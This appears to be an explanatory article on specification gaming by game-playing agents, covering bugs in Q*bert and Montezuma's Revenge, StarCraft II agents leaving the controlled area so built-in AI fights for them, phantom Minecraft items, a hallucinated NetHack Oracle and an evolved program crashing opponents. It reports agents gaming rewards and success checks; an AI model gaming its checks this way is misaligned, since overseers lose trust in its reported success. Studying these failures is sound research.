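# Game-playing agents that exploit emulator and simulator bugs, and arbitrary code execution through controller inputs

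## Fixed action spaces and the layers beneath a game

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses one input from a fixed list at each step of a game. Researchers train such agents on board games, video games and simulated robots, mostly to test how well a learning method works. Occasionally an agent finds inputs that trigger an error in the software, and the game does something nobody designed. Human players deliberately look for the same kind of error, and on some consoles they have used it to run their own instructions using only button presses.

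A game-playing agent usually has a short list of possible inputs. A Go program can choose a point on the board or pass. An agent that plays the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, can move a joystick and press one button. Such a list does not obviously limit the effects the agent can have.

The argument that a fixed action space confines an agent to its game can start with Alexei, a player in *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) who sees his video game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. If player and game have no other contact, an agent with 18 inputs cannot edit a file, rewrite the rules or change its score except by scoring, because none of those inputs does any of those things. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) accepts a version of this argument, stating that an agent in a sandboxed simulator, sealed off from the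 outside world, cannot affect the specification of its own task, whereas an agent in the real world can.

Even in Go, though, the list of allowed moves can be used for more than playing well. The forum post *AI Safety, Anthropomorphizing, and Action Spaces* points out that DeepMind's program AlphaGo could in principle spell out a threat in stones, and says it doesn't because its model of the game contains no human psychology.

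### States, actions and two sets of rules

Most of these agents come out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, set out its standard terms for Atari games:

- The *agent* is whatever chooses the inputs, and the *environment* is everything that responds to them.
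- The *action space* $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of inputs the agent may choose from at each step.
- The *state* $s$ is the complete condition of the environment at one moment.
- The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each action. On the Atari it is usually the change in the game's score.
- A *policy* assigns to each state a probability for every action. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward rises.
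- An *episode* is one playthrough, from a reset to a natural end such as the loss of the last life.

What remains is the environment's own behaviour, which a transition function describes:

$$s' = T(s, a)$$

The transition function $T$ takes the current state $s$ and the chosen action $a$ and returns the next state $s'$. In a game with dice, $T$ would return a probability for each possible next state. The original Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so $T$ only needs to return a single next state.

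$T$ can mean two functions. The intended rules, $T_{\text{int}}$, are what the designer meant each input to do in each situation, and the implemented rules, $T_{\text{imp}}$, are what the running software and hardware do with that input. A *glitch* is behaviour that follows from the implemented rules but breaks the intended ones, so that $T_{\text{imp}}(s,a) \neq T_{\text{int}}(s,a)$.

Both functions take the same actions, so fixing $\mathcal{A}$ restricts what can go into $T$ without determining which states result. The list of inputs limits an agent in the usual sense only if the designer anticipated every state the agent can reach under $T_{\text{imp}}$. Whether that is true depends on the software, and nobody can tell from the list alone.

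A game has too many possible input sequences and memory states to check them all. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) calculate in *The Arcade Learning Environment* that 18 actions at 60 frames per second give $18^{60}$, or about $10^{75}$, input sequences for a single second of play. Many of these sequences have the same effect, but no tester tries more than a tiny fraction of the rest. The console's 1,024 bits of working memory can hold $2^{1024}$ patterns, roughly $10^{308}$, and a designer thinks about very few of them. The manual and the designer's expectations define part of $T_{\text{int}}$, but most memory patterns probably have no intended outcome. $T_{\text{imp}}$ gives an outcome whenever the machine keeps running. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, that designers leave many constraints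 implicit and an agent is "bound only by what is actually implemented."

### From the joystick to the host computer

Several layers together determine $T_{\text{imp}}$, and an error in any of them can change it. The original console has four such layers.

The *controller* converts hand movements into electrical signals. Farebrother and Castro (2024) explain in *CALE* that pins in the Atari joystick signal to the processor which of nine positions the stick is in, three along each axis. The fire button is either up or down, which makes 18 possible combinations. A hand can move the stick smoothly, but the pins register only the nine positions. Farebrother and Castro built a version of the Atari test bed in which an agent picks any angle and distance for the stick, and its choices still trigger the same 18 events. When they set the threshold for registering a push very high, the four corner positions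 became unreachable, so changing the controller alone can remove inputs.

The *game program* is stored in the cartridge's read-only memory (ROM), which typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes. The ROM receives an address and returns the instruction or data stored there. Button presses cannot alter its contents.

The Atari's 128 bytes of *working memory* (RAM) hold the values that change during play, such as the positions of objects, the number of lives and the score. The processor writes these values to RAM and reads them back when needed. Registers and timers hold other values, but Machado and colleagues note that the RAM and the joystick input are enough to infer the next state, so for practical purposes the 128 bytes are $s$.

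The processor runs at 1.19 megahertz, which allows about 20,000 clock cycles per frame. It fetches an instruction from the address held in an internal counter, carries it out, and advances the counter. These instructions read the joystick, read and write the RAM, and send values to the circuits that draw the picture. An intended rule such as "the player loses a life on touching an enemy" exists in the machine only as instructions that compare some bytes and change others.

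Researchers seldom use the console itself. They wrap three further layers around the game, all of them software or the machine that runs it.

An *emulator* is a program that imitates a console so that its games run on another computer. The usual emulator for the Atari is Stella, which is open source. It takes the cartridge's contents and one of the 18 joystick events, computes what the console's processor would have done, and outputs the screen image and the RAM. It can produce up to 6,000 frames per second, compared with the console's 60. It can also save a copy of the RAM, registers and address counters, called a *save state*, from which play can resume exactly.

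Save states let researchers measure $T_{\text{imp}}$ directly. One search program that Bellemare and colleagues tested tries different actions from the same state and treats those that lead to the same emulator state as duplicates. In the shooting game *Beam Rider*, the down action does nothing, and the fire button has no effect while an earlier shot is in flight. The number of actions with distinct effects therefore changes from moment to moment, although the action space always contains 18 actions.

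The *training interface* connects the agent to the emulator. The standard one for Atari games is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare and colleagues built on top of Stella to give researchers several dozen games through one common set of commands. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how ALE checks that each action from the agent is one of the 18 before passing it to Stella. The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, ALE's current documentation, lists action 0 as doing nothing, action 1 as firing, and action 11 as pushing right while firing. ALE also sends the screen image back to the agent, calculates the reward (typically by subtracting the previous frame's score from the current score), and reports whether the game has ended.

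The interface also has settings of its own, none of which belongs to any Atari game:

- It usually repeats each chosen action for four frames, which leaves the agent 15 decisions per second and cuts the number of possible one-second sequences from $10^{75}$ to about $7 \times 10^{18}$.
- By default it offers most games only the actions that have an effect in them. In *Breakout*, where the player slides a paddle to and fro, four remain.
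- In the current version it repeats the previous action instead of the new one with a probability of 25 percent. Machado and colleagues introduced these *sticky actions* because a game that always starts the same and always responds the same rewards an agent for memorising a sequence of inputs.
- It can end an episode after a set number of frames. Bellemare and colleagues needed this for games such as *Tennis*, in which a player who never serves can keep the match going for ever.

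The last layer is the *host computer*, which runs the emulator, the interface and usually the agent in its own memory. The Atari's 128 bytes of memory are a small array in the emulator, and the reward is a number in another program. The agent's choice is a whole number from 0 to 17. The claim that an agent cannot get out of its game depends on how the emulator and the interface handle that number.

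In simulated robotics, a *physics engine* takes the place of the cartridge and console. This program computes the motion and contact of simulated bodies in small time steps, and MuJoCo is a widely used example. The agent's action is typically a list of forces for the robot's joints, each within a fixed range. The engine uses these forces and the current positions and speeds to work out which bodies touch and to compute the positions and speeds one step later. The designer's intended rules are the mechanics of real solid objects, plus whatever the task adds. The implemented rules are a numerical approximation of these, so some gap between $T_{\text{imp}}$ and $T_{\text{int}}$ exists from the start, but it matters only where an agent can gain from it.

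### Glitches and badly chosen rewards

If the researchers reward the wrong thing, an agent can behave absurdly even in a game that works perfectly, with no gap between the two sets of rules.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, though most people take its aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and they trained an agent to maximise it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timed to hit them just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the agent scored on average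 20 percent higher than human players.

OpenAI reports no bug. Targets give points and come back after a while, and a boat can turn in circles. In the notation above, $T_{\text{imp}}$ and $T_{\text{int}}$ agree at every step, and the fault lies in the researchers' choice of reward. Dharna and colleagues add that the reward cannot be judged apart from the course: without the lagoon, or with the targets laid out a little differently, the same reward would probably not have produced the circling. (They also list CoastRunners among the Atari games of the Arcade Learning Environment, which is a slip. OpenAI ran it in Universe, its own software for training agents.)

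A less striking case, again with the game program working correctly, comes from the first ALE experiments. Bellemare and colleagues compared their learning agents with simple baselines, and in *Tennis* doing nothing scored best. A player who never serves never loses a point, and the resulting score of zero was higher than the learning agents' scores.

Krakovna and colleagues use the term *specification gaming* both for exploiting a poor reward and for exploiting a weakness in the environment. They define it as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they count the training environment as part of the specification along with the reward. Dharna and colleagues separate agents that exploit a poor reward "within the intended mechanics" from those that exploit a weakness in the environment. Their division is more useful for examining what a fixed action space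 limits. The CoastRunners boat and the agent that played the Atari game *Q\*bert* were both maximising the score, but the boat used only what the game's designers had provided for, while the *Q\*bert* agent gained a huge number of points from a bug. Of the two, only the *Q\*bert* case is evidence that inputs can do more than designers mean them to.

A surprising move is poor evidence of either fault. In its second match game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played Move 37 on the fifth line, where Go players learn to use only the third or fourth, and some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. The move was legal under both sets of rules and helped AlphaGo win the game, which was exactly what DeepMind had rewarded it for doing.

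### Speedrunning

Much of the best evidence about implemented rules comes from people who play for speed. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) defines *speedrunning* as finishing a game as fast as possible, often under extra constraints that the players agree on. Speedrunners study a game's bugs closely and try tricks that broke other games, a practice they call *glitch hunting*. In a *tool-assisted speedrun* (TAS), a human author works out the inputs frame by frame, usually with an emulator and its save states, and software plays them back with perfect timing. The most extreme of these runs achieve *arbitrary code execution* (ACE), which means they make the processor run instructions of the player's choice instead of the game's own. One run of *Super Mario World*, for example, writes code into the console's memory and executes it. The instructions written into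 memory are called the *payload*.

A finished tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) is a list of timed button presses, which is also what a game-playing agent produces, so legal inputs can produce anything a TAS does to a game. Dharna and colleagues suggest that human players respect unwritten constraints through common sense. This may be true of casual players, but it is plainly not true of the people who make TASes.

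Speedrunners' tricks may not be available to trained agents, because researchers often give agents less control than a controller offers. Cook and colleagues mention speedruns of *Resident Evil 7* in which the player opens the graphics menu several times to change the frame rate, and they know of no agent whose action set has included a game's settings. *Super Mario Bros.* runs at about 60 frames per second, but agents in a research competition based on it chose an action only 25 times per second, too seldom for tricks that depend on pressing a button in one particular frame.

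## Bugs in the game program: Q*bert and Montezuma's Revenge

An agent can trigger bugs in the program on an Atari cartridge even without single-frame tricks. The best-documented example is in *Back to Basics* (2018) by Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter of the University of Freiburg, who found it by accident. They were testing whether a very simple training method from the 1970s could match the more elaborate one that OpenAI had used on Atari games a year earlier. They tried it on eight games, and in one of them, *Q\*bert*, their agents exploited two bugs.

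### Training by evolution strategy

The method is an *evolution strategy*, which makes random changes to a policy and keeps a blend of the changes that scored best. The policy here is a neural network. It takes in the last four screen images it has sampled, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. About 1.7 million adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what the network outputs. If $\theta_t$ is the full list of weights after $t$ rounds of training, the next round goes as follows:

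1. Make 798 copies of $\theta_t$ and add different random noise to each. Copy $i$ has the weights $\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is a list of 1.7 million draws from a normal distribution and $\sigma$ is a fixed step size.
2. Let each copy play one game and record its score.
3. Sort the copies by score and discard all but the best 50.
4. Take a weighted average of those 50, in which better copies count for more. The result is $\theta_{t+1}$.

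With the noise lists renumbered so that $\epsilon_1$ belongs to the best copy, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\epsilon_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\ln 50.5 - \ln j}{\sum_{k=1}^{50} (\ln 50.5 - \ln k)}$$

This gives the best copy about 8 percent of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.02 percent. Only the order of the scores matters, so the top copy has the same influence whether it beats the runner-up by one point or by a million. The method also doesn't account for how a copy got its score. If a copy triggers a bug by chance and the points put it in the top 50, its parameters go into the average like any others.

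Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three training runs per game, each using 400 processors for 10 hours. One processor tracked progress and the other 399 each evaluated two copies per round, for a total of 798. They label this setting "5 hours" because 800 processors would have needed half the time. They also saved an earlier network from each run, labelled "1 hour". Games continued after the agent lost a life, so that training could favour strategies that span several lives, and lasted at most 25,000 steps. In their tests, each game started with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, which slightly shifts the timing of later events.

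The results were often unimpressive. In most *Seaquest* runs, the agent ended up diving to the sea floor and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out.

### Luring an enemy off the pyramid

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the level ends when every cube has changed. Enemies, including a purple spring-like creature called Coily, chase the player.

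One agent collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the first level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy jumped after it and died, which earned the agent points, and the agent repeated this over and over.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues explained this in two ways. In the February 2018 preprint of *Back to Basics*, they wrote that the agent loses a life with each jump but that killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life. In the proceedings version, later that year, they wrote that for some unknown reason the game does not count the jump as a lost life, and that this "turned out to be a known bug".

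If the preprint is right, the agent gives up a life to score points that earn it another. In that case $T_{\text{imp}}$ and $T_{\text{int}}$ agree, and the behaviour resembles the boat circling its lagoon in CoastRunners. The agent is instead using a glitch if the proceedings version is right.

The proceedings version is more likely to be correct, because a human player independently described the same bug. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on the AtariAge forum, a player called FujiSkunk listed ways to get unlimited points on the first level. One is to jump off the top of the pyramid just as Coily jumps onto the top cube. Coily follows, and the player's death doesn't count. FujiSkunk said this works every time.

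### The level that does not end

The other *Q\*bert* behaviour was new to the researchers. The agent completes the first level and then jumps from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game does not advance to the second level as it should. The cubes start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly 1 million before the time limit ends the game.

Only one of the three training runs produced this. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over 30 test games for each final network, and results from the Freiburg group's own version of OpenAI's method. Each column is sorted separately, so a row does not show one run over time.

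| Simple method, "1 hour" | Simple method, "5 hours" | OpenAI's method, "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

No network from the one-hour mark scored above 8,000, so whichever run found the bug had not learned to use it by then.

The mean of 263,242 does not describe any typical game. According to the preprint, 22 of the 30 test games gave a low score, which leaves eight in which the bug appeared. Thirty games with that mean add up to about 7.9 million points, so even if the 22 failures had scored nothing, the eight successes would have needed only 987,000 each. The standard deviation allows a slightly better estimate. Suppose a share $p = 8/30$ of the games ended near some high score $H$ and the rest near a low score $L$. Then

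$$\text{mean} = pH + (1-p)L, \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(H - L)$$

The published figures give $H \approx 981{,}000$ and $L \approx 2{,}100$. If the published standard deviation is a sample standard deviation, the estimates become 969,000 and 6,500. Either way, the eight games near a million account for nearly all of the mean. In the other 22, this agent probably played *Q\*bert* worse than the agent in the row below it, which scored about 16,700 every time.

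All 30 games used the same deterministic network and differed only in the number of idle steps at the start. That number made no difference for several of the other *Q\*bert* networks, as the zeros in the table show, but the bug evidently depends on timing that this network could not correct for. In *meta_pop*, a repository of code for the experiment, liorfuks gives the same count of 8 in 30 and tells users to rerun the agent until the bug appears.

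### Cartridge or emulator

Many people heard about the bug from news reports that wrongly suggested it could be in recent software that Atari owners never ran. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* says the researchers used an updated version of the game rather than the original. Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs*, which retells a report from The Verge, describes the games as desktop ports and places the bug in the port.

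But as a player pointed out in a second AtariAge thread, started by LS650 (2018), the researchers' software ran the cartridge's own program, which is a port only in the sense that the Atari 2600 version adapts an arcade game. The remaining alternative was an error in the emulator, Stella. One player in mckafka99's thread suspected this after trying and failing to move at the end of a level.

A test on a real console can separate the two. Chrabaszcz and colleagues state in the proceedings version that someone has since reproduced the bug on an original Atari console. A player called gsampson35 had reported in mckafka99's thread in March and April 2018 that he had done so on his own machine, and had posted a video. He said to follow the agent's route through the level, pause for a split second when the level ends, and then move. Movement works only on the bottom two rows. FujiSkunk recognised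 the bug from years of ordinary play. It had happened to him often enough that he had never taken it for a hardware fault, but he couldn't trigger it reliably and usually died before noticing any extra points.

The Atari Compendium, a website that catalogues bugs and hidden features in old games, notes that repeating the agent's exact moves makes a red Coily appear, which ends the blinking round, both on a real cartridge and in Stella. So a player on a console can move around a finished pyramid, and that part of the bug is in the game program. But neither gsampson35's posts nor the Compendium's entry reports a console game that came close to a million points. The agent may have moved in a way that kept the red Coily from appearing, or the old version of Stella inside the training software may behave differently at that point. The first explanation seems more likely, since the Compendium found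 no difference between cartridge and emulator, but nobody appears to have checked.

### What players think causes it

Chrabaszcz and colleagues give no cause for the blinking level, and Knight, in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug*, reports that even the game's creator was unsure what was happening. The players on AtariAge offered several explanations, all of them conjecture:

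- FujiSkunk connected the bug with moving the joystick while the game is still adding up the end-of-level bonus, and thought that Coily has to be on the board when the level ends. When it happened to him, the next level would sometimes start in a completely different colour.
- A player called carlsson noticed that the agent was on its last life and wondered whether finishing the level in that condition overwrites some memory location.
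- CapitanClassic suggested that the bug needs up and down, or left and right, at the same time.

The last of these is hard to reconcile with the experiment if it means pressing opposite directions together, because none of the joystick's nine positions does that. FujiSkunk's explanation has the most support, because gsampson35's recipe also depends on moving just after the level ends. If it is right, the program still accepts joystick input during a sequence in which the designer expected the player to do nothing, but this doesn't explain why the score keeps rising. Two posters hoped that someone would trace the fault through the cartridge's machine code, but the thread ends in August 2018 without an answer.

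### The treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* is much harder for a learning agent. The player explores a maze of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding hazards, and often needs hundreds of precise actions to earn any points. Each level ends in a treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points appear. After a short time the character drops through the floor and the next level begins.

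Human players documented a way to stay in the treasure room. The Atari Compendium's entry on *Montezuma's Revenge* credits it to Enrique Rodriguez and calls it the treasure room "curse". A player who enters the room and keeps pushing against the right-hand side until the music stops does not fall through the floor. Gems keep appearing, and the player can collect them until the score counter passes 1 million and restarts from zero, but can no longer leave the room. As in *Q\*bert*, the bug occurs while the program is ending a level, when pushing the joystick has no obvious purpose.

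*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a search method that also found the treasure room bug. The method stores promising game states, returns to them and explores further with random actions. In 100 runs on *Montezuma's Revenge*, it solved the first level 57 times. In 51 of those 57 runs, the highest-scoring sequence of actions it found used the bug.

These sequences came directly from the search, not from a trained network. In a second stage, Ecoffet and colleagues used such sequences as examples to train a network, after removing those with the bug so that it would not inflate their scores. The bug makes it impossible to leave the treasure room, so a sequence that reaches a new level cannot have triggered it in the level before. The researchers therefore dropped every sequence that had not reached the highest level found in its run.

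In another version, they gave the search program some knowledge of the game, including the number of the current level. This version strongly favored exploring from the furthest level reached, so a state one level behind got a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have had. The scoring was the same and the treasure room could still be exploited, but none of the highest-scoring sequences used the bug, because the search scored more by solving further levels.

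Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) guard against the same exploit in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* by discarding any test game in which a trained agent receives 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points.

Their own search program then found a bug in *Montezuma's Revenge* that they believe nobody had documented. It occurs in a room with a torch and a rolling skull. If the character jumps left from the rope on the right and touches the platform where the skull rolls, the game takes away a key and awards points. Keys open doors in this game, so the game may be treating the platform as a door, but this is a guess. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the search program could keep fetching it and triggering the bug indefinitely, and it stopped exploring the rest of the game.

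Mhammedi and Cohan blocked this with a detector written for this one bug. Whenever the program earned points, the detector compared a small patch of the screen with stored pictures of the room, then checked for sudden movement around the rope in the last four frames. If it found both a match and movement, the search treated the character as dead and continued from another state. They attribute the bug to the game itself, but they observed it only in the emulator and report no console test, so its source is less certain than it is for *Q\*bert*.

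## Flaws in the emulator and the training interface

Years before Mhammedi and Cohan's search program, another agent benefited from a reappearing key in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers who trained it at first blamed the emulator. If they were right, the game's own code was working correctly.

An emulator may compute a different next state than the console would. A training interface may incorrectly register what happened in the game and give the agent a reward it hasn't earned, or it may let another program take control. A move can also disrupt a program that receives it, such as an opponent.

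### The reappearing key

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained a network with the help of one recorded game. They had played it themselves, with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and had reached 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. (Expert players report more than ten times that score without such help.)

Training started near the end of a recorded demonstration, where the agent had to match the demonstration's score over only a short stretch of play. Once the agent did this in at least 20 percent of its practice games, the training program moved the starting point slightly earlier, repeating this until the agent was playing the whole game. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. The reward was the game's own score, so the agent gained nothing by copying the demonstration where another route scored higher.

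The finished agent scored 74,500, which is 3,000 points more than the demonstration. Salimans and Chen attribute the difference to diamonds the agent picked up. Almost nine minutes into the game (4:25 in the double-speed video), a key reappears, and the agent also uses it to proceed differently from the demonstration.

OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), the description that accompanies the code, attributes this to "a flaw in the emulator". In the paper, Salimans and Chen call it "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and explain that enough time had passed for the key to return. They give no reason for the change, and neither text reports a test on a real console.

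The paper's explanation is more plausible. An emulator error would have to bring back one particular object after a delay and otherwise leave the game playable, whereas a timer in the cartridge's program could easily do this. Mhammedi and Cohan's observation also fits a timer, although they too played in the emulator. Taking the key on a console and waiting would settle the matter. Without such a test, the only support for the claim about the emulator is the researchers' own statement, and they seem to have dropped the claim.

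The reappearing key is weak evidence that an agent has ever exploited an emulator. The agent used only ordinary joystick movements. Nobody reports a fix, and none was needed if the game's designer meant the key to return. Only one training run succeeded, so the evidence also comes from a single agent, and that run had to be restarted from a checkpoint halfway through.

The agent's high score depended on the emulator carrying out its actions exactly. Its average fell to 10,000 with sticky actions, and to 8,400 when 1 percent of its actions were replaced with random ones. Up to 30 idle steps at the start did little harm, and most of those games still matched the demonstration's score. Salimans and Chen conclude that the network doesn't yet generalise as well as a human player, whose score falls less under such disturbances.

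This drop doesn't help identify the source of the key. A key that returns with time would return under sticky actions too, if the agent survived long enough to see it. The average score was 10,000 points, so most of these games probably ended well before then.

### Who commands the units in StarCraft II

There is better evidence of faults in the training interface. Even a simple interface needs rules that the game's designer never had to write, such as how to determine when a game is over. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* explain that the Arcade Learning Environment stops the emulation at the end of an episode and waits for its own reset command. This is separate from the Atari's reset, so an agent cannot restart a game by pressing buttons.

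Interfaces to larger games leave more room for error. *StarCraft II* is a war game in which players command armies in real time. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of small battles in the game in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. An agent can move its unit in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy within range. The maximum number of actions available to an agent ranges from 7 to 70, depending on the battle.

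The game also contains software that commands units by itself. One program plays the computer's side against human opponents, and idle units fight back without orders when attacked.

Jakob Foerster, one of SMAC's developers, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without *reward shaping*, which is extra reward for intermediate successes such as damaging an enemy. The rewards rose, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control". StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the agents' units and fought well enough to earn the reward.

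The agents needed only move commands, and each command worked as intended. The fault lay at the boundary between the interface and the game engine, where a unit that crossed a line came under the control of the game's built-in AI. The agents' list of actions then no longer limited what their units did. According to Dharna and colleagues, the developers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene.

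Samvelyan and colleagues do not mention this episode in their paper, but they do describe giving the agents modified copies of the normal units that neither look for targets nor return fire unless ordered to. They say they wanted agents to discover tactics themselves, with less influence from the StarCraft AI. This change may be part of the repair that Dharna and colleagues describe. If so, the "built-in AI" that fought for the agents may have been only the units' automatic responses rather than the program that plays against people.

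The developers could have confused the two, since they seem to have been wrong about what controlled the other army. Samvelyan and colleagues state that the built-in AI commands the enemy units at its "very difficult" level. Tests in *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, suggest otherwise. In three of the battles, removing the computer opponent from the game changed neither the enemy units' behaviour nor the rewards. Their only order appears to come from a script in the map file that sends them towards a set point, attacking as they go. Researchers had by then used the benchmark for four years, apparently without knowing this. The tests concern the enemy units in the released software, so they don't contradict Foerster.

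SMAC's agents also found a way to collect undeserved reward during battle. With reward shaping on, the interface rewarded them for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Units of the Protoss, one of StarCraft's races, have shields that regenerate over time. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents would spare these units, wait for their shields to recover, and then damage them again. As with the circling boat in CoastRunners, the game worked as intended, but the researchers had rewarded the wrong thing.

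### Phantom items in Minecraft

In *Minecraft*, players gather materials and craft them into tools that let them reach better materials. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that first imitated videos of human players and then improved through reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave it the same mouse and keyboard controls that people use, with 20 actions per second. Earlier projects had built ready-made commands for crafting, but the VPT agent had to use the game's menus, either dragging materials into slots or choosing an item from a recipe book.

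The agent played through MineRL, the software that turns Minecraft into a training environment. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) notes that researchers can specify the rewards in MineRL by hand, and OpenAI's researchers rewarded the agent for obtaining certain items. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory before the crafting grid had filled. The item then appeared in the inventory, although the agent had used no materials. The game didn't count this as crafting and didn't let the agent use the item, but the reward function counted it as a new item, so the agent still received the reward.

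Both the game and the training interface contributed to this. The game briefly showed an item that the player didn't have, and the interface counted it as obtained. The phantom item is harmless in ordinary play because players can't use it. It became valuable only when the researchers attached a reward to its appearance. The more humanlike controls probably mattered too, because an agent with a single command for crafting a table can't close the menu halfway through.

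The trick also stopped the agent from learning. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table but then had no table on which to make a wooden pickaxe. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was the main reason reinforcement learning failed when they started it from their general imitation model.

Dharna and colleagues do not report fixing the reward function. The problem disappeared when they started from a different model specialised in the first few minutes of human games, when players make tables and simple tools. They attribute this to the model's existing strong tendency to craft properly. Real tools, unlike phantom ones, lead to further rewards, so an agent that regularly gets that far gains little by going back to the trick. The reinforcement-trained agent in *Interpretability in Action* gets an iron pickaxe in about 80 percent of episodes.

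This changed the agent's behavior but did not fix the fault. The game distinguishes phantom items from crafted ones, so the researchers could presumably have rewarded crafted items only when the game recorded a crafting event.

### The hallucinated Oracle in NetHack

*NetHack* is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its monsters as letters and symbols. The NetHack Learning Environment is an interface for training agents on the game. In one of its tasks, the agent gets a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Learning agents had made no real progress on this task without human demonstrations, because they almost never reached the Oracle by chance.

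Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second reward. They showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of the short messages that NetHack prints during play and asked which message in each pair was preferable. From its answers they trained a function that scores any message. The agent then maximised a weighted sum,

$$r_{\text{total}} = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2\, r$$

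where $r_{\text{int}}$ is the score based on the language model's preferences, $r$ is the interface's reward for finding the Oracle, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are fixed weights.

The agent succeeded unusually often, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned this sequence instead:

1. Survive for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold turns up.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
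3. Find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if it attacks.
4. Stay alive while the hallucination makes that monster look like one creature after another.

When the monster happened to look like the Oracle, the interface detected the Oracle next to the agent and declared the task complete.

The fault in this case was in the interface's check for success, which relied on a character's appearance. Unlike the phantom item in Minecraft, the exploit involved no bug in the game. NetHack's designers meant hallucination to change how monsters look, and the agent used only ordinary commands for moving, fighting and eating.

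Dharna and colleagues give the success rate as 40 percent, while Klissarov and colleagues give about 30 percent. The higher figure may come from the 2024 version of *Motif* that Dharna and colleagues cite. Both figures measure how often the agent satisfied the check, which is very different from how often it found the Oracle.

To fix the fault, Klissarov and colleagues tested a version of the task that counts success only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Their method still performed well, though with a lower success rate. They also kept the original, faulty check and reworded the instructions to the language model without changing their meaning much. The new agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. A small change elsewhere in the training can therefore determine whether an agent exploits a fault that is available to it.

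Agents that received only the interface's reward didn't discover the trick either. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that seemed harmless separately produced the unwanted behaviour together. But the check was faulty before they added the second reward, which made the agent good enough at surviving to reach the fault.

### A move that crashed the opponent

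*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with simulated evolution, describes a 1997 student competition that had an effect beyond the game and its score. Students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe against each other on an infinitely large board.

One of the programs was a neural network produced by simulated evolution. Its output units calculated the coordinates of each move with an exponential function, so a small change inside the network could place a move very far away. If a unit outputs $e^x$, raising $x$ from 5 to 15 increases the coordinate from about 148 to about 3.3 million.

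Evolution produced a program that won many games by immediately playing an extremely distant move, which was useless for making a row of five. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

The collection does not specify how those programs stored the board, but a simple square grid gives an idea of the scale. A grid that extends $d$ squares along each side, with $b$ bytes per square, needs

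$$M = b\,d^2$$

bytes of memory. At one byte per square, a grid that reaches 1,000 squares out takes up one megabyte. At 100,000 squares it takes up 10 gigabytes, far more than a student's computer had in 1997. A program that stored only a list of the occupied squares would have needed a few extra bytes for the same move.

The collection confusingly calls these moves "non-existent", although an infinite board has a square at every pair of whole-number coordinates. The moves were legal under the game as described, and the competition evidently accepted them.

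The fault was in the opponents' own software, and a single move triggered it. The collection reports no fix. The students could have stored their boards in less memory, or the organisers could have limited the coordinates. The organisers could also have stopped counting a crash as a loss, which would have removed the advantage of causing one but left the opponents just as easy to crash.

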